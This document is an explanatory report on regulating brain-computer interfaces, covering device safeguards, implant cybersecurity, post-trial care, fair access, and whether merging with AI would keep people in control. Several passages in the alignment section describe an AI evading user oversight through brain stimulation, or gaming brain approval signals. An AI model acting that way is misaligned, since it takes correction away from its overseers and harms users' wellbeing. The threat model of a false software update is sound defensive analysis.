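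Medical devices show that some of the technical requirements are practical. In February 2025 the FDA approved a Medtronic implant for Parkinson's disease that adjusts its stimulation to the patient's brain signals, within limits set by a clinician. IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for medical equipment that responds automatically to the body, covers what should happen when the control system fails. Neither the approval nor the standard establishes whether an AI has learned a goal that conflicts with the user's wider interests.

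International principles are less specific. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of Neurotechnologies* (2025) calls the OECD's 2019 recommendation on neurotechnology the first international standard in the field. The recommendation is for governments and companies to promote safety and watch for misuse, but it is not binding and sets no test for a device's AI. The European Institute of Bioethics wants the EU to apply the precautionary principle to BCIs when it revises its device rules. Companies could then have to provide evidence that a device is safe before selling it, instead of regulators having to prove harm afterwards.

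In the United States, the FDA could demand much of this evidence when it reviews an implant or a stimulator, since a device that ruins its user's sleep is hard to call safe. The agency would have less opportunity to demand it for a headset that reads brain activity and influences its wearer only through messages on a screen, because the wellness policy could let a company sell the headset without anyone checking what its AI had learned to do.

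## Which other safeguards have been proposed, and have any been tested?

Even if the AI in a brain implant serves its user's interests perfectly, the implant might still reveal private thoughts, be hacked, or stop working because its maker went bankrupt.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations addressed these problems in their November 2026 report. Nexithon Technologies lists its nine recommendations:

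- Regulate BCIs by how people use them
- Protect the right to refuse
- Address unequal access early
- Protect neural data
- Promote reversibility
- Require accountability throughout a device's life
- Coordinate regulators within and between countries
- Monitor technical and market developments
- Consider what the public finds acceptable

To apply the first recommendation, a regulator would ask which ability a use affects, who benefits, who bears the risk, and whether people can genuinely refuse.

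The recommendations on neural data, reversibility, accountability and access concern the device and its supply. The table grades specific safeguards of this kind by the best evidence for each.

| Safeguard | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Password that unlocks a speech decoder | Tested in people, but only one person |
| Decoder trained to ignore imagined speech | Tested in the laboratory, on recordings |
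| Encryption inside an implant | Tested in the laboratory, on a research chip |
| Checks on who may change the software | Borrowed from computers and other medical devices |
| Removal of an implant | Done in people, with few long-term records |
| Money set aside for removal and repairs | Borrowed from mining |
| Support for at least 12–15 years | Only argued for |
| Binding code of practice for trials | Only argued for |
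| Subsidies, patent licences and permits | Borrowed from medicine and transport |
| Delayed release to make access fairer | Only argued for |

### A password for private thoughts

Speech implants for paralysed people normally decode attempts to speak. Researchers once had some reason to think the implants would not pick up silent thoughts. In 2023, *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* suggested that imagined speech largely bypasses the brain areas that control speaking.

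Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, three with ALS and one who had had a stroke. Brain activity for an imagined word resembled a weaker version of the activity for an attempted one. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance. When two participants silently counted coloured shapes, a decoder picked up rising numbers, although nobody had told them to count in words.

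When participants imagined sentences on request, the decoder's error rate with a 125,000-word vocabulary was between 26% and 54%. It could not produce accurate, complete sentences from free thought.

The researchers then tested a password. The decoder showed nothing unless the user first imagined saying "chittychittybangbang", which they chose because people rarely say it. One participant, a 68-year-old woman with ALS, imagined 40 sentences with the password and the same 40 without it. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials.

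The test was easier than daily life would be. The woman followed cues on a screen and used a vocabulary of 50 words, and the researchers had set the password's likelihood in the software at 50%. If the one error was an unwanted opening, it happened in one of the 40 sentences without the password. At that rate, someone who thought 1,000 sentences a day would open the lock by mistake 25 times a day. Kunz told The New York Times (2025) that the results were "an initial proof of concept more than anything".

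The password also protects only against accidental disclosure. The software has to keep decoding to recognise the password, so a company or hacker with access to the software might read decoded output that the screen does not show.

Kunz and colleagues also trained a decoder to treat imagined speech as silence. In tests on recorded brain activity, it still decoded attempted speech well and ignored imagined speech, but they did not test it in real time. This method would suit paralysed patients better than healthy users. A healthy person who attempts to speak will usually speak aloud, so an implant for silent typing would probably have to decode imagined speech.

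A physical switch would give stronger protection, because a device without power cannot decode anything. The Future of Privacy Forum and IBM recommended hard on/off controls in *How neurotechnology can benefit society while leading with privacy and ethics*. Most healthy users could operate such a switch, but many paralysed users could not, and they may need the password more.

### How could someone attack a networked implant?

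Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, modelled attacks on a typical implant with a wireless connection. An attacker might have physical access to the device, use a phone paired with it, join the same local network, or attack over the internet. They considered physical attacks less likely because the implant is inside the skull, so they concentrated on remote ones.

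If an implant connects to its user's phone, and the phone connects to the company's server, an attacker who steals an engineer's password could use the server to send every customer a false software update. The phone would pass it on, and an implant that did not check the update's source would install it. The attacker could then copy brain signals, disable the implant or, if it also stimulated the brain, change the pulses.

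Researchers have shown that changes in a user's surroundings can cause a BCI's software to misread brain signals, so an attacker might not need to enter the system. In a speech implant, such an error might produce words the user did not intend to say.

This threat model is hypothetical, but researchers have attacked other medical devices. In 2011 Li and colleagues demonstrated a remote attack on an insulin pump. A disabled brain implant could be harder to fix than a pump worn outside the body, because resetting it might require surgery.

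Schroder and colleagues want regulators to require four protections:

- software updates that do not need surgery
- strong checks on who may change the software
- encryption of data travelling to and from the brain
- as few network connections as possible

These protections can conflict. A remote update can fix a security flaw, but attackers can also use the connection that delivers it. Strict access checks could delay a doctor who has to adjust an implant in an emergency. Companies could reduce the risk from remote updates by making the implant accept only those with a valid digital signature, as phones do.

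Encryption is an important safeguard, but Schroder and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which none of seven earlier BCI designs encrypted its data. The seven included devices from Medtronic, NeuroPace and Neuralink as well as research designs. Newer versions may be better protected.

Engineers have had good reason to leave encryption out of implants, because it uses power and therefore produces heat. Brain tissue can tolerate only about one degree Celsius of warming, according to Sirbu and colleagues. The HALO chip, developed at Yale University, supports encryption while using no more than 15 milliwatts. This suggests that an implant could encrypt its data without overheating the brain, but a chip design does not show that a complete implant would resist a determined attacker for years.

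*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reviews other defences, from cybersecurity, hardware security and machine learning, that companies could apply to BCIs immediately. Since 2022, US law has required device makers to submit cybersecurity information when they apply to sell a new device. But a company that sells a headset under the FDA's wellness policy doesn't file this application, so no one has to check the headset's security before sale.

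### Who looks after an implant when its maker fails?

Second Sight, a Californian company, sold implants that gave some blind people a crude form of vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images through a portable processor to electrodes on the retina. The company stopped making these implants in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that more than 350 people had received them and could no longer count on repairs or spare parts. One man's doctors wanted to give him an MRI scan but could not find out from the company whether it was safe with the implant.

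Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had a brain implant that warned her of seizures. She wanted to keep it, but surgeons removed it after its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money. Sirbu and colleagues point out that the implant depended on a custom handheld device, and recommend that implants work with common technology instead.

Reversibility therefore involves more than surgery, because a person who has organised their work around an implant may lose income or confidence when it is removed, even if the operation succeeds. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a systematic review of research on removing neural devices, found that medical complications were a central concern in 83% of studies. Others discussed changes in thinking and behaviour, emotional well-being, identity and money. The 83% is a share of studies, so it does not show how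 often removal causes harm.

Good figures on implant removal are hard to find. Tu found that long-term monitoring of implants was incomplete and that researchers had limited data from devices removed from patients. Tu proposed following each person from before the operation until they stop using the implant, and recording the same basic information for every design. Hospitals have not yet tested this system.

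Stent implants like Synchron's are the easiest to insert because they avoid open-skull surgery, but they may be among the hardest to remove. The vein's lining grows over them, so doctors would generally leave them in place. A regulator that required full reversibility might therefore favour electrodes on the brain's surface, which need riskier surgery to implant. For healthy people, headsets are the only BCIs that are easy to take off, although removing one does not restore any skill the user has lost by relying on it.

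Patients in trials have few guarantees of continued care. *What happens after a neural implant study* reports that the United States has no uniform requirement to provide any services after a study ends. *Posttrial responsibilities to participants in neural device research* notes that most people who benefit from a device want to keep it, which may require check-ups, new hardware and software updates. Researchers meet these needs inconsistently.

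Sirbu and colleagues recommend that implants remain usable and updatable for at least 12 to 15 years. That might cover many older patients for life, but a healthy person who got an implant at 25 could lose support by 40.

A promise of support is also worth little if the company that made it no longer exists. RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations concluded that no current framework properly covers accountability throughout a device's life. The law could require companies to set money aside before they sell anything. US law requires coal companies to do this so that someone can restore the land if they go bankrupt, though the sums have sometimes been too small.

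Suppose removing an implant and caring for the patient afterwards costs $60,000. If a company with 1,000 customers failed and all of them needed their implants removed, the bill would be $60 million at once. An insurer could not spread that risk across the company's customers, because the failure would affect them all at the same time. It could spread the risk across several companies, but in a young industry they might fail together if investors lost interest.

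Another company could take over some of the work if it had the software and designs. The Open Knowledge Foundation recommends that people be able to repair their devices and move their trained neural profiles to new hardware. It also wants developers of all BCIs, not just medical ones, to be liable for harm regardless of intent. Opening a device to other repairers could weaken the strict access checks that security experts want. As a compromise, an independent organisation could hold the code and signing keys and release them only to an approved successor. Software buyers already use similar arrangements, but these would need testing on implants.

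Australian researchers have tried to agree on what patients should receive after a trial ends. *Recommendations on post-trial responsibility in implantable neural device research* explains that continued support requires specialist staff, hospital facilities and a lot of money, and may be impossible if a device proves unsafe or commercially unviable. The experts whom Higgins, Blakely and their colleagues consulted strongly agreed with all of the study's recommendations. The recommendations are useful guidance, but the experts' agreement does not show that patients do better when researchers follow them.

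Some help for participants would take little effort. Monash Lens' *Experimental brain implants are on the rise* suggests that, before a trial begins, research teams ask participants' own doctors which parts of later care they could provide. Care from their own doctors would reduce participants' travel and their dependence on the original team.

### What trial participants recommend

People who have lived with implants published their own proposals on 10 November 2026. The BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026) grew out of a year of online discussions among participants in implant trials, with help from two Canadian academics. It covers 13 areas, including consent, compensation, the privacy of brain data and care after a trial.

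The participants want more people to hear about trials. They say that doctors are sometimes reluctant to mention trials, and that mentioning one should not count as recommending enrolment. They also want prospective volunteers to talk to past participants and learn how to judge a trial's surgical support, financial protection and post-trial plans.

A healthy volunteer would need this advice at least as much as a patient. Without it, someone considering an enhancement implant might hear mainly from the company selling it. A former participant could describe the recharging, the repeated appointments and what happened when the study ended.

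The BCI Pioneers Coalition calls for a binding code of practice that ethics committees, funders and regulators could enforce. Until then, it asks research teams to put responsibilities, deadlines and funding commitments in writing. A volunteer could then check before surgery whether anyone had agreed to pay for removing the implant. The proposals draw on experience that few experts have, but no one has compared trials that follow them with trials that do not. People who join such discussions may differ from those who left a trial early or became too ill to take part.

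### Would wider access be fairer?

An implant that is private, secure and well supported will cost more. Even wearable BCIs cost hundreds to thousands of dollars, and GAO warned that this could make access unequal. Governments could subsidise devices, license them, or delay their release.

The earlier bonus-pool example shows why cheaper devices do not always help. Suppose the device's total burden of 4 consists of a price of 3 and discomfort of 1, and only 20 of the hundred workers can afford it.

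| Situation | Each user ends up with | Each non-user ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the device | – | 10 |
| 20 workers buy it | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| Taxes pay for everyone to have it | 6 | – |
| 20 workers get permits and pay a fee that all 100 share | 9.2 | 9.2 |

A **subsidy** removes the gap between users and non-users. But the 80 workers who could not afford the device fall from 8.3 to 6, because they now pay for it through taxes and no longer gain any advantage over anyone. The subsidy also increases the pressure to adopt. When 99 colleagues use the device, the last worker gains about 4 by adopting it if it is free, but only about 1 at full price.

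The result reverses if general use enlarges the pool enough. Subsidies therefore make the most sense for enhancements that help people produce something new or learn for its own sake. Access to an AI assistant made performance more equal in the Argentine experiment described earlier, but the participants were not competing for a fixed prize.

**Compulsory patent licences** could lower prices without a subsidy. In 2012 India allowed a local company to make a patented cancer drug, and the drug's price fell by about 97%. This might work for headsets, but much of the cost of an implant is surgery and aftercare, which a licence would not make cheaper. In the bonus pool, a lower price would also increase the pressure to adopt, just as a subsidy does.

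**Permits** would limit that pressure by keeping down the number of users. Sirbu and colleagues recommend restricting BCI enhancement to people with special permission, and compare this with the controls on prescription stimulants. Patients get around those controls by sharing pills, which they couldn't do with implants. A government might give permits to surgeons or rescue pilots, whose improved performance would help other people. Deciding who qualifies would be difficult, since every profession could claim to serve the public.

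If users had to pay for permits, the government could share the money with everyone else. In the table, a fee of about 4.3 leaves all 100 workers with 9.2, so those without the device lose much less. Singapore has auctioned a limited number of car permits since 1990. The auctions have controlled the number of cars, but a permit can cost more than the car, so wealthy people can more easily afford to drive.

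**Delayed release** would keep an enhancement off the market until most people could afford it. This could interrupt the loop of wealth and enhancement that Seth described. However, prices often fall because early buyers pay for factories and further research, so a delay might postpone the affordable version too. Wealthy people could also buy the enhancement abroad during the delay.

Safety is the stronger argument for a delay. If the delay exempted treatment, five more years of patient records could show how often implants fail and how well surgeons can remove them.

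## Would restricting enhancement leave people safer from AI, or weaker?

Most safeguards slow enhancement down or make it more expensive. Some technology founders think delay is itself dangerous, because AI may soon become far more capable than any unaided person. If they are right, a rule that keeps brain implants from healthy people could leave those people unable to control AI.

### The case for merging with AI

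Humans became much smarter than other primates, such as gorillas and chimpanzees, and pushed them into small habitats, and Elon Musk has said that people could meet a similar fate, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*. He described Neuralink's long-term aim as "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". According to ITPro's *Elon Musk*, he thinks the main obstacle is speed, since computers handle a trillion bits per second and people only about 10. He said a faster link to the brain "maybe solves the control problem".

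*Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reported that Musk planned to make more Neuralink implants this year so that people could keep pace with superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence work, wants to wait to have children until an implant can augment their intelligence.

Sam Altman argued in a 2017 essay, *The Merge*, that two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict, and he called a merge between humans and AI "probably our best-case scenario". He thought it might involve electrodes, or people might just become "really close friends with a chatbot". A ban on implants would not affect the chatbot version.

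The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy made a more detailed case in early 2024, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*. He expected superintelligence within three to ten years. He wanted companies to start with headsets that offer something popular, such as silent messaging. Users would then demand faster connections, and growing public acceptance would make it easier to get implants past regulators. In the United States, this plan could begin with headsets that the FDA's wellness policy exempts from review.

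The three men's arguments share most of these premises:

- AI will soon be much more capable than unaided people, and may disregard their interests.
- Nobody can slow AI down for long, because anyone who refused to stop would gain too much.
- A faster link to computers would let people keep up with AI, or keep it aligned with them.
- Enough people could have that link in time.

The premise about AI's abilities looks stronger now than when Altman wrote, because AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Nobody knows whether superintelligent AI would disregard people's interests, but current methods cannot rule it out.

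The premise that nobody can slow AI is more doubtful, and it fits badly with the rest of the argument. Implants take years to develop, so people who hope to merge with AI have as much reason as anyone to want AI delayed.

### Would a faster link let people keep up?

Musk's figure of 10 bits per second is a reasonable estimate of how fast people can express information. A fast typist produces about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English text carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can guess many of the letters.

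Current implants do not beat that rate. In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, reached 8 bits per second in a cursor test, while its engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes the progress of speech implants from spelling out letters to conversational text, which healthy people can already match by talking.

A better implant might not raise the limit much, because people may also think slowly. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister found in 2024 that people work at about 10 bits per second in tasks from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, although their senses take in vastly more. They expected an implant's user to communicate at about the same rate. McConaghy disagrees. He says that he thinks much faster than he talks, and that people might one day send each other mental pictures. Estimates based on behaviour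 could miss some of what goes on in the mind, but nobody has shown that a healthy person can use an implant to express it faster.

Even a large gain in speed might not last. The pseudonymous blogger niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, argues that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction, which helps only by a constant factor. If an implant makes people twice as fast at supervising AI, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. More generally:

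time gained = AI's doubling time × log₂(improvement from the implant)

If AI's capability doubled every six months, it would take about 20 months to match the gain from an implant that made its user ten times as capable. If progress then became twice as fast, it would take ten months. Capability has no agreed unit, so these figures are only illustrative, but a one-off improvement cannot keep up with something that keeps doubling.

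The researcher Carl Shulman similarly wrote in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023) that the available enhancements would not let people keep up with human-level AI for more than "a few weeks or months", because AI would keep improving while brains stayed much the same. He argued that a person working with an AI would soon contribute almost nothing.

Competition would then put the merged person at a disadvantage. A company whose AI waits for a person's approval could lose business to one whose AI does not, just as the worker who refuses a device loses income in the bonus-pool example. niplav points out that the AI limits the performance of a human-AI pair at first, but the human limits it once the AI is better at the task. As noted earlier, people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two alone, which suggests that the human is already the limit in some tasks.

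### Would a faster link keep AI aligned?

Developers already train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. McConaghy also wants faster links because, he suggests, a brain link could supply such feedback continuously and so keep each person's AI aligned with that person's goals.

According to niplav, this assumes that feedback can make an AI trustworthy. An AI whose goals differed from its user's would have a reason to stop the user from interfering, and a device that can stimulate the brain might give it a way. Shulman also doubted that it was wise to give an untrusted AI access to human brains. He added that a helpful AI would understand from people's speech what they wanted.

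Brain signals may also be a poor guide. In the earlier example of the headband that hides fatigue, the user became more satisfied even as their work and sleep got worse. An AI that learned from signs of approval in the brain could find ways to produce that approval without doing anything useful.

A device that only records would avoid some of this danger. According to niplav, it might let people judge an AI's plans more quickly or give the AI better information about human values. But researchers could test that with a few volunteers, without selling implants to the public.

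*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) models the natural brain as having a fixed processing capacity, Φ. A machine can add any amount of computing power, but the brain cannot exchange more information with it than Φ allows. A person's ability to give valid consent therefore has a ceiling, while AI's ability grows exponentially and eventually passes it.

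This result depends on the assumption that the processing that makes consent valid must happen in the person's own brain. Anyone who accepts Clark and Chalmers's view that a tool can be part of the mind could reject that assumption. But in practice, someone whose implant recommends a thousand decisions an hour will still approve most of them without understanding them.

### Making a few people much smarter

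Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent researcher on the dangers of AI, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and supports making people smarter as one way to use the time. More intelligent researchers might then work out how to align AI.

This plan avoids several objections to merging. It needs perhaps a few dozen exceptional researchers, whereas McConaghy wants millions or billions of people to have a fast link. The researchers also would not have to outperform AI forever. Shulman thought enhancement would help mainly by improving early decisions, such as how to align the first human-level AI.

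Enhancing alignment researchers could still backfire if developers of more powerful AI received the same enhancement. Suppose alignment research needs ten more years and dangerous AI is six years away. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, alignment research takes five years but dangerous AI arrives in three. If only the alignment researchers have it, they finish in five years, a year before dangerous AI arrives. The plan therefore works best with tight control over who gets the enhancement, rather than an open market. Such control would be difficult because alignment researchers often work at the companies that build the AI and can change jobs.

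Intelligence also differs from wisdom. As niplav observes, many people building potentially dangerous AI are already very intelligent. Enhancement might help them recognise the danger, or just help them build the AI sooner.

No one knows how to make an adult much smarter. Shulman noted that much of the variation in people's cognitive ability arises during early brain development, so greatly improving an adult's ability with an implant seems difficult. Changing genes would take decades to have an effect, because a child born from an edited embryo in 2028 would not turn 25 until 2053.

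### Is there enough time?

*We have to Upgrade*, the 2023 essay Shulman was replying to, argues that people must greatly increase their own intelligence before they lose control of AI. Its author guessed that the upgrade would take about 15 years, but that people would keep control for only about six. By those estimates, people would lose control around 2029 and the upgrade would arrive around 2038.

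Removing regulation would probably not close that gap. If approval rules accounted for five of the 15 years, abolishing them would bring the upgrade forward only to 2033. The author described the estimates as very uncertain, but some readers were even more pessimistic. One, who had left a neuroscience PhD to work on AI, thought it would be easier to delay AI than to speed up enhancement by the same amount.

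The hardware supports that pessimism. The 2026 essay *not prosthetics* compares the number of channels, or separate connections, in current implants with the number its author thinks major enhancement would need.

| Device | Approximate number of channels |
|---|---|
| Synchron's stent | 16 |
| Neuralink's implant | 1,000 |
| Paradromics' speech implant | 1,600 |
| Precision Neuroscience's surface array | 4,000 |
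| Author's estimate for major enhancement | A few hundred million |

Going from 4,000 channels to 400 million would take about 17 doublings. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled roughly every seven years. At that pace, reaching 400 million channels would take more than a century. Even if the number doubled every year, it would take until the 2040s.

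The requirement of a few hundred million channels is a guess, and a useful enhancement might need far fewer. The comparison is at least sensible, since about 200 million fibres connect the two halves of the brain. The author thinks such an implant would need fibre-optic cables, external power and probably liquid cooling, and doubts that the FDA would approve a "permanent bundle of cables and pipes exiting patient's head".

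Merge Labs hopes to avoid much of this hardware, but the same author puts its approach at least a decade away, even with a lot of help from AI. An AI that could solve such hard problems quickly might be the one people were worried about. Shulman thought it could soon produce something more powerful than a BCI, such as a computer simulation of a human brain.

Restricting sales of enhancement implants does little to make people less safe from AI today, because no such implant would let anyone keep up with AI systems. Restricting research could do more harm to their safety. The reader who had left neuroscience complained that academic institutions obstructed biomedical work aimed at raising people above normal ability. A government could forbid sales and still let volunteers join carefully supervised trials.

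### Could brain access make a dictatorship permanent?

Faster development also has dangers. Rafferty (2020) argued in *A new x-risk factor* that BCIs could help a repressive government last indefinitely. Dictators often fall because they can't tell who is secretly disloyal, or because their own officials turn on them. A government that could read thoughts would find its opponents before they acted. If it could also stimulate their brains, it might punish rebellious thoughts or replace anger with loyalty.

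Rafferty feared that BCIs would trap more and more countries in dictatorship. At present, democracies can collapse, but dictatorships can also become free. Suppose 5% of free countries become dictatorships each decade and 10% of dictatorships become free. In the long run, two-thirds of countries would be free. If BCIs stopped dictatorships from ever changing, the number of free countries would instead halve about every 135 years, until none remained.

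Rafferty estimated the chance of permanent worldwide totalitarianism within a century by multiplying five probabilities:

70% × 30% × 5% × 90% × 90% ≈ 0.9%

Rafferty's estimate combines five chances: that advanced BCIs become widespread, that some government uses them to control its people, that such rule spreads worldwide, that it reaches everyone, and that it never ends. Rafferty called the figures for these chances cautious and was only moderately confident that they were right to within a factor of ten. If the chance of government use were 10% and the chance of permanence 30%, the combined chance would be about 0.1%.

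The 70% may be too high. The decoders described earlier had to be trained on each user's brain activity, and a dissident could refuse to cooperate. They also could not turn free thought into accurate sentences. Complex ideas probably take a different form in each brain, so a decoder trained on loyal volunteers might not work on anyone else.

Surgery would be another obstacle. If 500 hospitals each implanted 20 people a day for 300 days a year, a country with 50 million adults would need almost 17 years to reach them all. A government could start with soldiers and officials, whose loyalty matters most, but that would give its enemies a good reason to rebel before the programme was complete. It could also use AI to analyse phones, cameras and messages, which would be far cheaper than operating on everyone.

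Brain reading might help prevent some disasters. Shulman suggested that American and Chinese leaders could use it to confirm that they were telling the truth about a treaty on advanced AI. Free countries might also check that generals meant to obey the constitution. But both uses would require a lie detector much better than any that exists, and each side would have to trust it. A leader could also sincerely promise to keep a treaty and later change their mind, or not know about a secret laboratory.

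A ban on enhancement in free countries would not stop a dictator from developing these tools. But a large consumer market could make them cheaper and give many people implants before a democracy collapsed. The most relevant safeguards would stop governments from requiring the devices, keep recordings out of central databases, and let users disconnect without anyone's permission. A future dictator could repeal these laws but would find it harder to add remote control to implants built without it.

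### Human nature and equality

Other people would restrict enhancement even if it didn't add to the danger from AI or dictators. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that equal rights rest on a shared human nature, which biotechnology could alter. He wanted governments to ban some practices, such as reproductive cloning, and to create agencies that could distinguish treatment from enhancement.

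In the same year, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning and heritable genetic changes. They feared that altered and unaltered people might see each other as separate species, and that one group might enslave or kill the other. Their treaty would not cover BCIs, because children do not inherit their parents' implants. An adult who gets an implant also leaves later generations free to choose differently, at least in law.

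The concern about human nature can still apply to implants. Jotterand and colleagues worry that linking the brain directly to AI, bypassing speech, sight and movement, would blur where a person's own agency ends. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the merge with AI Altman describes would itself end the human species, the fate it is supposed to prevent. That argument depends on whether someone who has merged with AI is still human, and Altman himself wrote of people designing their own "descendants".

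In 2009, the philosopher Allen Buchanan replied to the argument about rights. He argued that people have equal moral status because they pass a threshold, such as being able to reason about how to act, so someone with a better memory gains no extra rights. This is a good answer in principle, but it does not show that powerful people would respect it. Fukuyama's worry about equality is more convincing as a prediction about politics than as a claim about human nature, especially if only the wealthy can afford enhancement.

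### The freedom to change one's own mind

Supporters of cognitive liberty base their case on individual rights. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, who helped propose the fiduciary duties for brain devices, argued in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) that people should have a right to self-determination over their brains, covering both mental privacy and the choice to enhance. She accepts that this right has limits.

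The disagreement is mostly about which harms to others justify a limit. A driver whose headset impairs their judgement may injure someone, and nearly everyone would accept a rule against driving with one. It is less clear whether a limit is justified for the first worker in the bonus-pool example, who gains at colleagues' expense. Someone who worked longer hours could also take part of their colleagues' bonuses, and few people would make that illegal.

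Still, many of the workers might themselves vote to limit the device, which is a reason to treat it differently. Cognitive liberty is therefore a stronger argument against banning enhancements that people want for their own sake than against limiting those they buy only to keep up with others.

### The reversal test

Some opposition to enhancement may come from an unexamined preference for the way things are. In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for this bias. They would ask someone who thinks raising people's intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. If the person thinks lowering it would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is about the best.

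Bostrom and Ord added a second test. In it, a pollutant in the water is about to damage everyone's brain, and doctors use a permanent treatment to keep intelligence at its present level. Years later the pollutant disappears, so people will become smarter than before. Hardly anyone would want to damage their brains to restore the old level. They argued that people who would accept this increase need a reason to oppose a similar one brought about directly.

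Opponents of brain implants often have a reason to treat an implant differently from the disappearance of a pollutant that harms memory. The disappearance is free and safe, while an implant involves surgery, maintenance and dependence on a company. Someone can consistently welcome a better memory and reject an operation to get it. Bostrom and Ord accept that risk and the burdens of change can justify keeping things as they are.

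Competition provides another answer. In the bonus-pool example, the pool is fixed, so doubling or halving everyone's output would leave each worker's share unchanged, and doubling it would require every worker to pay for the device. A costly change in either direction can therefore be wasteful even if the present level is not ideal.

Jacob Nebel (2015) questioned whether favoring the status quo is always a bias. He argued that it can be rational to value something partly because it already exists, as people do when they keep an old friend instead of trading them for a slightly better one. Steve Clarke (2016) thought Bostrom and Ord's test was useful in fewer cases than they had claimed. The test works best against the claim that greater intelligence would be bad in itself, and is much less useful for showing that a government should allow a particular device.

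### What each position would regulate

People who disagree about enhancement often want rules for different things, so a government could adopt several of their proposals together.

| Position | What it would restrict | What it would allow or support |
|---|---|---|
| Merge with AI | Little beyond unsafe devices | Faster trials and wide access |
| Enhance alignment researchers | Advanced AI, and who gets the enhancement | Trials with selected volunteers |
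| Prevent permanent repression | Compulsory devices and government access to brains | Devices that users can disconnect |
| Protect human nature or equality | Enhancement, or its unequal distribution | Medical treatment |
| Protect cognitive liberty | Compulsion and secret interference | Enhancement by informed adults |

The widest agreement is that enhancement should not be forced on people. Fukuyama and Farahany could both oppose a law that required healthy adults to have implants, and McConaghy's plan depends on people wanting the product. Persson and Savulescu are a rare exception, as they suggest that safe moral enhancement should perhaps be compulsory. A government could therefore ban compulsory implants and headsets without first deciding whether enhancement is good.

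The agreement weakens when nobody gives an order. A supporter of cognitive liberty sees a worker who buys a headset to keep up with colleagues as making a choice, but someone concerned about equality may think the worker had none. The merge argument, that people will lose control of their future unless they connect their brains to AI, adds to that pressure. If that were true, refusing would hardly be a free choice, but the evidence that a connection would save them is weak.
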